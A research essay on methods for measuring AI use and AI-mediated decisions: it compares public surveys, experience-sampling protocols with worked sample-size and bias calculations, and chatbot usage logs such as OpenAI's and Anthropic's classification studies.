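The main objection to surveys of conscious AI use is that they omit the use people don't notice, which may be most of the total. For example, someone who watches videos recommended by AI could truthfully answer every question about chatbots or AI services without mentioning them.

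Pew also asks a broader question: "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" In February 2026, 36% of adults said at least several times a day. Only 16% used a chatbot that often, so at least 20% of adults must have been counting some other kind of AI. Another 34% said they interacted with AI less than several times a week, which is hard to reconcile with Gallup's finding that almost everyone had used an AI-enabled product in the past week.

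Pew's series is a poor guide to how exposure to AI has changed. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, 28% of respondents said they interacted with AI at least several times a day. The figure fell to 22% in early 2024 and then climbed to 36%. Chatbots went from almost no users to half the population in that time. It seems unlikely that people's contact with AI shrank during the first year of that growth, so what they meant by "AI" probably changed.

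When Gottfried and colleagues asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 3% search engines and 2% social media. People answering a general question about AI may therefore be thinking largely of chatbots.

A survey of chatbot use would miss some of the people who read AI summaries in search results. Pew found that 60% of adults read these summaries, 30% don't, and 10% aren't sure. Only 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot.

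Epoch AI's March poll suggests that few readers of these summaries think of themselves as using an AI service. Of the 21% of adults who said they had used Google's Gemini, 47% said they had done so by seeing a summary in ordinary Google search results. That is about 10% of all adults, compared with the 60% who read AI summaries in Pew's survey. Pew asked whether people ever read them and Epoch AI asked about one week, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. The answers also show that "use" means different things to different people, since some who see a summary report using Gemini while others say they haven't used AI.

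For home devices, Pew tried to overcome the problem by explaining the technology. For example, it asked people whether they had a thermostat, told them that some thermostats use AI to learn a household's heating patterns, and then asked whether theirs did. In response, 18% of adults said they had a doorbell that uses AI, 13% a vacuum cleaner and 11% a thermostat. No more than 4% of adults were unsure about any one device, but that figure leaves out people who wrongly believe their device doesn't use AI, because they would answer no.

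None of these surveys checked people's answers against the AI features on their devices. Gallup's comparison comes closest, but it too relied on what people said they had used. It shows that awareness is low, but not how much AI each person encountered.

### What conscious use is good for

Defenders of the recommendation reply that governments need to know about conscious use in its own right. Writing a useful prompt and checking the answer take skill. Someone without that skill still gets a ranked feed every time she opens Instagram, so including feeds in the measure would hide the skills gap that a training programme is meant to close.

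Lazer and colleagues found that 74% of workers with a graduate degree use AI for work at least monthly, compared with 30% of those whose education ended with high school. Among users whose employer had trained them, 83% said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of users without such training. Employers may choose to train the people whose jobs suit AI best, which could explain some of this difference.

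People can explain why they don't use AI only if they know that they don't use it. In Pew's survey, 29% of those who didn't use chatbots said a major reason was that they didn't know how, while 60% said a major reason was lack of interest. Courses might help the first group but would do little for the second. Usage logs couldn't have revealed these reasons because they contain no data on non-users.

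The reply is convincing about skills and access, except that if educated people are better at recognising AI, some of the measured gap will be a gap in recognition. This problem is small when a question names ChatGPT and larger when it mentions machine learning, as the Census Bureau's does. The reply doesn't establish that conscious use is a good measure of attention share in the wide sense, which the subgroup never claimed.

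### Questions about delegation

None of the five American surveys measures what share of a person's choices involved AI, and neither does Eurostat's. They count people who use AI, sometimes sorted by frequency or purpose. Pew reports that 20% of adults use chatbots for medical advice, but that figure includes both people who asked once about a rash and people who ask before taking any pill.

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, a survey, estimates that Americans spent 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI in August 2026, or about two hours of a 40-hour week. This is close to a measure of AI's share of attention during paid work, but it does not show what the AI decided.

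Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) is the closest thing to a survey of delegation. In July, the survey asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common work tasks. It found that for 20% of them, AI now does entirely or almost entirely at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common, at 7.1%. The question leaves out work that people used to do themselves, but in the March poll, 20% of employed AI users said that AI had taken over some of that work.

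Epoch AI also asked workers what they did with AI outputs. They used 66% unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked or redid only 5%. This could mean that they are leaving decisions to AI, or that they check the output carefully and find little to correct. Delegating a task is also different from delegating a decision. An analyst who has AI clean up a spreadsheet has delegated hours of work but perhaps no important decision, while a manager who asks it which of two candidates to interview has delegated a decision that takes a minute.

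In March, only 9% of the AI users Epoch AI surveyed, or about 5% of adults, had ever used an AI system that completed tasks autonomously.

Some surveys ask people about dependence or control. Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of users felt they were growing too dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. The United Nations Development Programme has asked how much "freedom of choice and control" people expect to have in five years as AI becomes more integrated into daily life. These feelings matter, but they may not match how much AI mediates a person's decisions. Someone can feel dependent after handing over one important decision, or feel in control while AI ranks every option she sees.

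A survey could ask directly for the decision share, but respondents would have to know how many choices they had made as well as how many involved AI. Ruth could easily report that an agent had booked her trip, but she would find it much harder to say how many other decisions she had made that day.

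## The case for asking people at the moment of choice

Ruth couldn't say how many decisions she made last week, but if a message on her phone asked her now, she could probably describe her latest one. She might answer that she chose soup over a sandwich, that little was at stake and that nobody helped her. Psychologists who study everyday life argue that only a question asked this close to the event can capture a choice, how much it mattered and who settled it. *From Who experiences stress to When It Occurs* points out that people are more likely to recall situations that were important to them, recent or unusual. Ruth would therefore remember a chatbot's advice about her lease for much longer than its advice about lunch.

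In *Is confidence in decisions related to feedback?*, Hogarth (2004) takes the idea from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who wanted researchers to sample situations as well as people. In a study published in 1944, Brunswik had an associate follow a student around Berkeley over four weeks, stop her at irregular moments and ask her to estimate the size and distance of the things she could see. This gave him a fair sample of what she looked at, though she was the only participant. Researchers who sample choices in this way can estimate the decision share without anyone having to count a week's decisions. If AI played a part in 10% of the sampled choices, the estimated share is 10%.

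### Prompts, reports and reconstructed days

Standard experience sampling asks people questions at moments they can't predict. In *Evidence That a Psychopathology Interactome Has Diagnostic Value, Predicting Clinical Needs*, a wristwatch beeped once at a random time in each of ten 90-minute blocks between 7.30 a.m. and 10.30 p.m., for six days. The blocks spread the beeps across the day, and the random timing kept people from preparing for them. The researchers discarded reports completed more than 15 minutes after the beep, because earlier work had found late reports less reliable. Answering so soon leaves little room for memory error, but 60 interruptions in six days is a lot to ask of participants.

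Researchers can instead ask people to report every event of a certain kind, such as a purchase. This avoids interrupting them, but they have to remember to report. In *Implementation of Self-Initiated Event-Contingent Ecological Momentary Assessment for Environmental Exposures*, people used an app to record unpleasant sounds and smells. Of the 37 who used it, 28 later admitted leaving out at least one, most often because they forgot.

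An end-of-day diary takes only one session, but by then people have had several hours to forget their choices. They may also put it off. *The Healthy Environments and Active Living for Translational Health (HEALTH) Platform* warns that participants with paper diaries could fill them all in at the end of a study to collect the full payment. Phones record when each answer arrives, which makes this easier to detect.

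In the day reconstruction method, people divide the previous day into episodes, name each one and then answer questions about it. Going through the day in order may help them remember. But episodes typically last between 15 minutes and two hours, so a 20-second question to a chatbot would go unrecorded within an episode called "cooking".

In *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*, Cobb and Gross randomly assigned 17 people to random prompts, event-triggered reports or day reconstruction. The average length of an episode differed significantly between random prompts and day reconstruction. They think this may mean that people reconstruct times less accurately. Day reconstruction spared people the interruptions but didn't clearly leave them more satisfied. The experiment was small and covered one day. Everyone also answered the detailed questions the next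 day, so the experiment mainly tested the value of taking notes at the time.

Cobb and Gross review an earlier study of snacking that is more worrying for estimates of the share of decisions that involve AI. Prompts and a diary that people filled in whenever they ate gave comparable figures for energy intake at a given moment but different totals for the day. The share depends on two totals, the number of decisions that involve AI and the number of all decisions, and people may forget to report ordinary choices more often than choices that involved AI. Random prompts are therefore the better starting point, because they don't rely on people noticing when they have a choice to report.

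### Two samples of everyday decisions

Hogarth sampled the decisions of 24 business executives and 10 students by text message. He messaged them in about five ten-minute segments each day, picked at random between 9 a.m. and 7 p.m. for executives and between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. for students. After each message, participants filled in a short questionnaire about their most recent decision, which could be "any decision or judgment that you make", however trivial. The students did this for 12 days and the executives for one or two working weeks.

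The executives gave usable answers to 613 of 876 messages (70%), and the students to 585 of 605 (97%). When a message arrived, the typical executive had made her latest decision 14 minutes earlier and the typical student 9 minutes earlier. Most decisions were simply to do something, such as have a coffee. Only 36% of the executives' decisions and 16% of the students' involved several alternatives.

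Hogarth also asked people whether they knew, or would ever know, if they had made the right decision. They said no for about 40% of decisions. Yet they were confident or very confident in almost 70% of decisions, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they expected to find out. If this also holds for choices people make on a chatbot's advice, their confidence will be poor evidence that the advice was good.

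To test whether recall could replace the prompts, Hogarth asked another 25 students to estimate the same things from memory for the previous two weeks. They estimated that they got feedback on 70% of their decisions, whereas the students who were prompted reported it for 52%. They also recalled being more confident (76% against 66%). He didn't assign students to the two groups at random, so some of the difference may come from the students themselves. Still, the 18-point gap in feedback is a good reason not to replace the prompts with one question at the end.

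A much larger study, *Go with your gut! The beneficial mood effects of intuitive decisions* (2024), collected 6,779 decisions from 256 people over 14 days. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans beforehand. When participants reported that they were about to make an everyday decision, the researchers randomly told them either to follow their intuition or to analyse the decision carefully. Deciding improved people's mood, more so when they used intuition. They were also more likely to carry out intuitive decisions than analytical ones.

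That is fewer than two decisions per person per day. Hogarth's figures imply far more. If students made decisions at random times but at a steady average rate, a median of 9 minutes since the last one would mean about 4.6 an hour, or 55 in a 12-hour day. Two AI-assisted decisions a day would be about 4% of 55, but more than the average participant's total in the 2024 study. People who choose which decisions to report evidently leave out most of the small ones, so their reports can't provide the denominator for AI's share of decisions.

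Hogarth's participants had some freedom too. They said they had made 16% to 23% of their decisions frequently and "without really thinking", and Hogarth suspected the real figure was much higher. He suggested that an investigator could shadow a few participants, as Brunswik's associate had done, and compare the decisions they reported with what they actually did.

### Diaries of AI use

Diefenbach, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable AI*, had 32 students at LMU Munich keep an AI diary for ten days. The students chose when to write and handed in a summary of their notes at the end. The researchers extracted 315 statements about encounters with AI, 173 about gains and 232 about losses.

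Sometimes the students chose to use an AI system, for instance to ask ChatGPT for help planning meals. They also encountered AI without seeking it out, as when Netflix recommended a film or an automated agent answered the phone. In other cases they weren't sure whether they had encountered AI, such as when they passed an advertisement with a suspiciously perfect couple or received an unusually well-worded email. A survey that accepts only yes or no would force them to guess in these uncertain cases.

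The 315 statements amount to about one per student per day. Anyone who opens Netflix or Instagram encounters AI more often than that, so the diary is better read as a record of encounters that students found worth noting than as a count of all their encounters. About 12% of the losses concerned control or autonomy, but that is a share of statements and doesn't measure how many choices AI influenced.

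Other recent diary studies also start from AI use. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), participants logged each chatbot use for four days, noting which model they chose and why. *Generative Confidants* (2026) collected entries after conversations in which people sought emotional support. *Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* followed 173 American employees for ten days to study how they responded to working with AI. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Psychological Effects of AI in Everyday Environments* uses prompts to study flow, or absorption in a task. *More than Decision Support* (2026) came closer to covering the alternatives to AI. Its 25 patients submitted 587 entries over four weeks, recording visits to clinicians as well as AI use, but not the health choices they made without consulting either.

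The closest thing to a measured share of AI-mediated time comes from Brody, Schwindt and colleagues, in *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students*. Every three days for three weeks in spring 2025, they texted American medical students to ask how long they had studied in the past 72 hours and for how much of that time they had used AI. On average, students reported using AI for 35.8 of 185.6 minutes, or 19%. Students in the clinical years reported 31%, and those in earlier years reported 16%.

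The sample weakens this estimate, because only 71 of the 1,332 invited students enrolled, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to join. The reported study time, about three hours in three days, also looks too low for a medical student, so some may have reported only one day's work. That mistake wouldn't change the percentage if they made it on both questions, but it would show how easily people misread a reference period. The 19% is a share of study time, so it doesn't measure what the students decided.

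None of these studies estimates a decision share, because none samples all of a person's choices, with and without AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, June 2026) also found too little evidence in the wider literature to say how widespread delegation is, since most studies measure people's intentions, willingness or self-reported use. *Beyond Tools* (2025) doubts that numbers alone can capture how people delegate everyday decisions, which range from managing tasks to planning social life. That is a good reason to interview some participants afterwards, but interviews with heavy users can't show how common such delegation is in the population.

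### A protocol for the decision share

A study estimating the share of decisions that AI systems mediate could prompt people at a random moment in each of five three-hour blocks between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m. The message would read: "Think about the half hour before this message. What did you choose or decide, however small? Include anything you left to another person, an app or a device. List each choice in a few words."

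The phone would then pick one of the listed choices at random and ask:

1. How much would it matter to you if this turned out to be the wrong choice?
2. Before the choice, did you get information or advice from a person, a website, an AI system (such as ChatGPT or an AI summary in search results) or none of these? Tick all that apply, or "not sure".
3. If you consulted AI, did it recommend a particular option?
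4. If so, had you already favoured that option?
5. Did you take the recommendation, and did you check it first?
6. Who made the final choice: you, another person or an AI system?
7. If AI was involved, who would have settled this without it: you alone, someone you know, a professional, or nobody because the question wouldn't have come up?

Most people would answer only questions 1, 2 and 6. The answer about checking matters because Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "AI delegation" to mean basing a consequential decision on an AI answer with little verification or comparison. Others would call that taking advice. Researchers could calculate the share under either definition if they recorded the steps separately.

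Question 4 is there because people often consult AI about something they have nearly decided. The research company Dscout intercepted 2,000 people as they arrived at ChatGPT or Gemini. *5 Things We Learned Observing 2,000 Verified AI Users* (Brown, 2026) reports that many of those who asked about major decisions wanted a second opinion before committing. If Ruth already wanted the cheaper flight and a chatbot recommended it, she followed the recommendation, but it may not have changed her choice.

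The last question adapts one from Dscout, which asked all participants how they would have accomplished the task "before AI existed" (Brown, 2026, *How Are People Using AI Daily?*). For learning, shopping and major decisions, more than 70% named a search engine. These answers are guesses about what people would have done, so they are weaker evidence than the answers about what happened. But they help distinguish cases where AI replaces a doctor's judgment from cases where it replaces a web page.

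The decision share is then

Σ(n × a) ÷ Σn,

where n is the number of choices a person listed at a prompt, and a is 1 if AI played the stated part in the choice that the phone picked and 0 if it didn't. The sums run over all answered prompts. Multiplying by n is necessary because the one choice that the phone picked represents everything on the list. Researchers can calculate one share for choices in which people consulted AI, another for those in which they took its recommendation, and a third for those it made itself.

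Asking only for the latest choice, as Hogarth did, would give a different answer when choices come in bursts. Suppose Ruth plans a holiday with a chatbot from 9 to 10 a.m., making 12 choices, one every five minutes. She then makes 12 more without AI, one every hour from 10 a.m. to 9 p.m. Half of her 24 choices involved AI. But at a random moment between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m., the chance that her latest choice involved AI is only 1 in 13, or about 8%, because the planning took up one hour of the 13. The half-hour list corrects this, since every choice has the same chance of falling within the half hour before a prompt. How finely to divide such a planning session into choices is a matter of definition.

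### How many people and how many prompts

Suppose 500 people receive five prompts a day for seven days and answer 70% of them. That gives

500 × 5 × 7 × 0.7 = 12,250 answers,

or 24.5 per person. Assume for simplicity that each answer includes one choice. If all 12,250 were independent, an estimated share of 10% would have a 95% margin of about 0.5 percentage points either way.

They aren't independent, because someone who consulted AI about one choice is more likely to have consulted it about the next. The intraclass correlation measures this as the proportion of all the variation that comes from stable differences between people. At zero, a second answer from Ruth is as informative as an answer from a stranger. At one, it adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is

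1 + (24.5 − 1) × 0.2 = 5.7.

The 12,250 answers are therefore worth about 2,150 independent ones, and the margin becomes

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 5.7 ÷ 12,250) = 0.0127,

or about 1.3 points.

The assumed correlation of 0.2 may be too low. Brody and colleagues measured correlations of 0.47 for the percentage of study time with AI and 0.55 for the minutes, which would widen the margin of error to between 1.8 and 2.0 points. However, each of their entries covers up to three days, which averages out much of the moment-to-moment variation, so the correlation between single choices is probably lower.

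Doubling the number of prompts to ten a day would reduce the margin only from 1.27 to 1.22 points, while doubling the number of people would reduce it to 0.90. For the same reason, answers that list no choice would hardly affect precision, even if they made up a third of the total, as long as the number of people stayed the same. Differences in the length of people's lists would widen the margin somewhat, as unequal weights do in any survey.

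An answer rate of 70% is realistic. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 adults in four European countries answered an average of 63.4% of prompts. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* pooled 23 studies and found an average of 78.6%, though a new study could plausibly fall between 49% and 93%. At 63.4%, the margin of error would still be about 1.3 percentage points. The danger of a low answer rate is that the moments people miss may differ from the ones they answer.

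### Being asked may change behaviour

Five prompts a day, each with several questions, could make people think harder about their choices or remind them that they could ask a chatbot. The 2024 study of intuition shows that an intervention just before a decision can affect what follows, although its participants received instructions on how to decide, not just questions about it. The proposed prompts cover only choices that people have already made, but they may still influence later ones.

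The little direct evidence on whether asking people about their AI use changes it is mildly reassuring. Brody and colleagues found no significant trend in use over seven diary entries, whereas one might expect a trend if the questions gradually encouraged or discouraged use. But they had surveyed the students about AI before the diary began, so any immediate effect of being asked would already have been present in the first entry. A study of 71 people could also miss a modest trend.

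Researchers can reduce the problem by describing the study as one about everyday choices and mentioning AI only as one possible source of advice, as in question 2. They can also test for it by giving a random half of the 500 participants the AI options from the first day and the other half from the fourth. If the two groups gave different answers on the fourth day, three days of questions about AI would be the likely cause. But with only one day's answers, and an AI share of around 10%, the difference would need to be about 3.4 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. To rule out a smaller effect, researchers would need more participants, or usage logs from before and during the study.

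### Busy moments go unanswered

People are least likely to answer when they are driving, in a meeting or looking after a child. One of Hogarth's executives answered only 15% of messages, and several kept their phones off for long stretches. In the four-country study, participants answered less often at weekends, and less often in the afternoon and evening than in the morning.

Unanswered prompts can bias the measured share even when the answer rate is respectable. Suppose a third of prompts arrive at busy moments, when people answer half of them and AI plays a part in 20% of choices. At other times, people answer 80% of prompts and AI plays a part in 8% of choices. If people make choices at the same rate at both times, the true share is 12%. The overall answer rate is 70%, but the share among answered prompts is 10.9%. This systematic error of 1.1 percentage points is nearly as large as the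 sampling margin.

Weighting the answers so that weekends and evenings count in full would correct part of the bias, but not the part that comes from differences between busy and quiet moments within the same evening. Hogarth told executives who found a message late to answer as though it had just arrived. Researchers could give the same instruction, mark these answers as late and check whether they differ from the on-time ones, rather than discard all answers after 15 minutes. They could also telephone a random tenth of participants in the evening and ask about one prompt they had missed. Participants would remember less by then, but even rough answers would show whether AI was more common in the missing moments.

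Shorter questionnaires and fewer study days would make answering easier, as Hogarth suggested after his first group of executives struggled with a two-week study. Paying for each answer may encourage people to respond, but it also rewards them for inventing answers to prompts they missed, so the nine studies pooled in *Reported Affect Changes as a Function of Response Delay* kept payment independent of the number answered.

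### Rare decisions are easy to miss

Random prompts record many everyday decisions, such as what to have for lunch, but very few major ones, such as whether to accept a job offer. If each of the 500 participants made one major decision a month, they would make about 117 in the study week. The 35 half-hour periods cover 17.5 of roughly 105 waking hours, and people answer 70% of prompts, so participants would list only about 14 of the 117. The phone would select even fewer for the follow-up questions, which would be too few to estimate a share.

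Asking people to report major decisions as they make them is the natural remedy, since event-triggered reports suit rare and clearly defined events. To catch decisions that people forget to report, researchers could end the study with a checklist covering work, housing, health and large purchases over the previous three months. That is far too long for people to remember routine choices such as lunch, but they tend to remember important and unusual events. If each person made one major decision a month, 500 people would have about 1,500 to report over those three months.

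AI's share of major decisions should be reported separately from its share of everyday ones, because pooling the two would hide the share for major decisions. At 55 choices a day, one major decision a month would make up less than 0.1% of the total, so AI could settle them all without visibly changing the overall figure. Hogarth argued that small decisions deserved the attention he gave them because their consequences add up and the habits they form carry over into large ones. Someone who lets a chatbot choose her lunch every day may be readier to let it choose her pension, but only a study that recorded both kinds of decision could test this.

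## The case for usage logs

A usage log records a 20-second question to a chatbot as reliably as a two-hour conversation. Users don't have to recall the question later for a diary or survey, or interrupt what they are doing to answer a message about it. Computational social scientists, who study behaviour through large digital records, therefore argue that researchers should record AI use where they can instead of asking people about it. Companies that run AI services have begun to publish such records.

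Logs also show when people use AI, in more detail than any survey could provide. Anthropic found that people ask its Claude models for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. On April 14, the day before the US tax filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

Survey respondents may also under-report their AI use to make a better impression, as Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) warn in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*. And a single survey question can miss much of how people use AI. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Only 12% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but of the 237 who shared their chats, 93% had at least one conversation that a model classified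 as companionship. The two figures can both be right, since a main reason needn't be the only one, but the survey question alone would have made companionship look rare.

Researchers can get logs from AI providers, from panels of people who let a company monitor their browsing, or from users who donate their own records.

### How a model labels conversations

ChatGPT's users send more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary by the United Nations University. That is too many for people to read, and users wouldn't want people reading them, so providers use a language model to classify them. Software removes names and other identifying details, the model labels each message, and researchers see only the totals.

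*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reprints a short set of instructions that it gave a model for classifying messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. To separate work from other uses, the model must answer 1 if a message is probably part of someone's job and 0 if it isn't. The instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work use. The model also sees the earlier messages in the conversation, because a request such as "make it shorter" means little without them.

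OpenAI (2026) also reports figures only for sufficiently large groups. It uses differential privacy, which adds a small, calculated amount of random noise to each published statistic so that nobody can infer any one person's data.

With samples this large, sampling error almost disappears. For a share of 40% among 1.5 million independent messages, the 95% margin is less than 0.1 percentage points. Most of the error comes from wrong labels. If the true share of messages asking for a task is p, then

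measured share = p × t + (1 − p) × f,

where t is the proportion of those messages that the model labels correctly and f is the proportion of all other messages that it wrongly adds to them. Suppose t is 85% and f is 10%. With a true share of 40%, the measured share is 34% + 6% = 40%, which is exactly right because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. But if the true share then falls to 30%, the measured share is 25.5% + 7% = 32.5%. The log would show a fall of 7.5 points when the real one was 10.

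Researchers who know t and f can solve the equation for p. To estimate t and f, people have to label some of the messages by hand, which is difficult for a company that has promised not to read them. OpenAI's researchers tested their instructions on WildChat messages instead. This is a sensible compromise, but WildChat's users chose an unusual website and knew that their conversations would be shared. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that such collections lean towards technical users, so the error rates may differ for other people's messages.

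### Asking, doing and expressing

The best-known study of this kind has the same title. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, followed the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. They sorted messages by what the user wanted:

- Asking messages seek information or advice, whether to learn something or to choose better.
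- Doing messages request that ChatGPT perform a task.
- Expressing messages do neither.

OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, draws on 1.5 million conversations. It classifies 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing.

The asking and doing categories don't show who made a decision, so they don't correspond to advice and delegation. One of the examples of doing in the model's instructions is a request to extract companies, people and dates from a text, which involves almost no choice. A user who writes "which of these two jobs should I take?" is asking, though the answer may decide which job she takes and affect her life for years.

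By the end of the study, doing made up 35% of messages, more than ten percentage points less than a year earlier, while asking had risen to just over half, according to The Independent. One reason is that a growing share of messages were unrelated to work, where doing is more common. Chatterji and colleagues found that these non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose doing was twice as common in work messages as in others, and made up 46% of all messages when 47% were about work. It would have made up about 63% of work messages and 31% of the rest. If work's share dropped to 30% and those rates stayed the same, doing would fall to about 41% of all messages. The change in work's share would therefore account for roughly half of the fall, even if people delegated no less at work or at home.

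OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, while "asking" is still the largest category outside work. This finding compares two settings rather than showing a change over time, as the title might suggest.

The data also leave out the accounts in which requests for AI to do a task are probably most common. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that the data therefore probably under-represent business and technical uses. OpenAI also removes users who give their age as under 18 and anyone who has refused to let it train models on their data. People who refuse may well be more careful about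 what they leave to AI.

### Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic publishes a series of reports on how people use Claude. It calls most of its measures "primitives" and produces them by asking Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex the task was and how much autonomy the user gave the model (Anthropic, 2026).

The index sorts conversations into five types, which fall into two groups. In automation, Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user. This group includes directive conversations ("translate this document") and feedback loops, in which the user returns with corrections ("make it more casual"). In augmentation, the user is more involved, either developing work with Claude, asking Claude to check their own work, or learning about something.

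In 2025, Anthropic reported a rise in "directive" conversations while OpenAI reported a fall in "doing". The two companies had different users and gave their models different instructions, and Anthropic counted only conversations that matched a task from someone's job. The next reports showed shifts in the opposite direction. Anthropic (2026) found slightly more augmentation in a sample of a million conversations from one week in February 2026 than it had found three months before.

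A sample from a single week can also reflect seasonal changes in use. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. The latest edition avoids this problem by sampling continuously.

The February report covered both what people type into Claude.ai, the chat service, and requests that companies' software sends directly to the model through the application programming interface (API). Anthropic (2026) describes the API traffic as mostly business use. API requests are far more likely than Claude.ai chats to be directive, and many need no person to take part, as when a program drafts sales emails or monitors a financial market. Automation in the API traffic fell sharply between November and February, but from a much higher level than on Claude.ai.

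Chat and API logs need to be analyzed together because work moves between them. Anthropic found that since August 2025 the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% in Claude.ai and risen by 14% in the API. Suppose 40 of 100 chat conversations and 40 of 50 API requests are automated, and programmers then move 20 automated tasks from chat to the API. Automation falls from 40% to 25% of chat conversations (20 of 80) and rises from 80% to 86% of API requests (60 of 70), but the overall share stays at 53%. Someone who saw only the chat log could wrongly conclude that people had become more cautious about automation.

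One instruction from one person can also appear dozens of times in the API data. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into many smaller requests, and the index labels each as a separate task.

Experience seems to make people delegate less, at least in chat. Users who had signed up six months or more before the February sample were much less likely than newer users to delegate through directive requests. They may have learned when Claude needs supervision. But early adopters differ from later ones in other ways, and the sample doesn't include people who signed up early and then gave up.

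### How much Claude decides

The most recent edition of the index, with data from spring 2026, comes closer to measuring decisions because it shows how often Claude's main output was a recommendation, which could directly affect a choice. A model identifies the main output of each conversation. In personal conversations, this was most often an explanation (25%) or a recommendation (22%), and it was a document in only 6%.

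A model also rates how much Claude decided on its own, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations, calculations and answers to questions score lowest, because the request largely determines the result. Apps, games and presentations score highest, because Claude has to choose among many possible versions.

Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap arose because people handed over more of the work on the same kinds of task, and the rest because they asked for different things. When both groups used the same model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. This supports Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy depends on a product's design as well as the model's ability.

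The autonomy score is a good measure of how much freedom Claude had within a task, but not of how much the outcome mattered. A conversation in which someone asks whether her chest pain needs a doctor would probably score low, since answers to questions are near the bottom of the scale, while one in which someone lets Claude design a birthday quiz would score high. To estimate how much people leave to AI in decisions that matter to them, researchers would also need to rate the stakes, and a transcript often doesn't contain enough about the person's life for them to do that.

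### Agents that act without step-by-step approval

For agents, the log could be more precise and record which actions a person approved before the agent took them. The figures in the latest index are only indirect evidence of this approval. The median conversation that produces a blog post in chat or Cowork has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt.

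A person who writes a single prompt may still approve actions along the way. Claude Code can ask permission before it runs a command, and the user can agree with one keystroke or turn off many of these requests. The number of prompts is the same in both cases, so a useful statistic would have to separate actions the user approved one by one, actions she permitted in advance, and actions she stopped.

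Even that would overstate human control where agents do a lot of work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

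At that ratio, an employee who works 40 hours a week has 240 hours of agent work to supervise. If the agents asked for approval every ten minutes, she would receive 1,440 requests a week, or one every 100 seconds of work. The log would record that she approved every step, but she could hardly have considered each one. Few people are in this position yet. Anthropic's staff are among the heaviest users of agents, while only about 5% of American adults in Epoch AI's March poll had ever used an agent.

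### Who may study the providers' logs

Providers control their logs almost completely. They choose the categories, write the instructions to the model, decide which accounts to include and publish the totals. OpenAI lets anyone download its aggregated data, but outsiders can't apply their own definitions, such as "the user followed a recommendation", to the messages themselves.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies for the company's analysis tool. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups independently analysed the aggregate results. This widens the range of questions but leaves the company as gatekeeper. If a provider's figures ever affected regulation, an auditor would need to check the labels as well as the totals.

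### Browsing panels

Media companies have monitored volunteers' computers for years to find out which websites people visit. Comscore, an American firm, gives households free software or other rewards for installing a program that records each page they open, when they open it and for how long. Comscore ignores visits of under three seconds and ends a session after 30 minutes without activity, so a page left open overnight doesn't count as eight hours of reading.

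Blank and colleagues used records from more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. The share of households that had ever opened ChatGPT on a home computer rose from 9.3% at the end of 2023 to 16.3% a year later. ChatGPT's share of all browsing time rose from 0.14% to 0.40%.

A provider's log can't produce a fraction like that second figure, because it doesn't record the time people spend on other sites, as the panel does. The figure is small partly because most households had never used ChatGPT. If the households that had used it browsed as much as the others, ChatGPT took up about 2.5% of their browsing time (0.40% ÷ 16.3%). The panel can also measure attention in the wide sense. YouTube took up 13.6% of browsing time in 2021, 34 times ChatGPT's share three years later, though viewers didn't find all of those videos through recommendations.

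The researchers also estimated how useful ChatGPT would have been to each household before it existed, a measure they call exposure. They took the 160,000 most visited sites and had a language model list five main activities for each. The model then judged whether ChatGPT could do or help with each activity. Wikipedia scored five out of five, the job site Indeed four, Google three, YouTube one and Facebook zero. A household's exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time that it spent on sites scoring four or five:

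exposure = Σ (share of browsing time on each site with a score of 4 or 5).

If Ruth's household spent half its browsing time on YouTube, 30% on Google, 12% on Indeed and 8% on Wikipedia, its exposure would be 12% + 8% = 20%. ChatGPT could help with three of Google's five activities, but Google doesn't count because the researchers assumed that people switch only when a chatbot can replace most of what a site offers.

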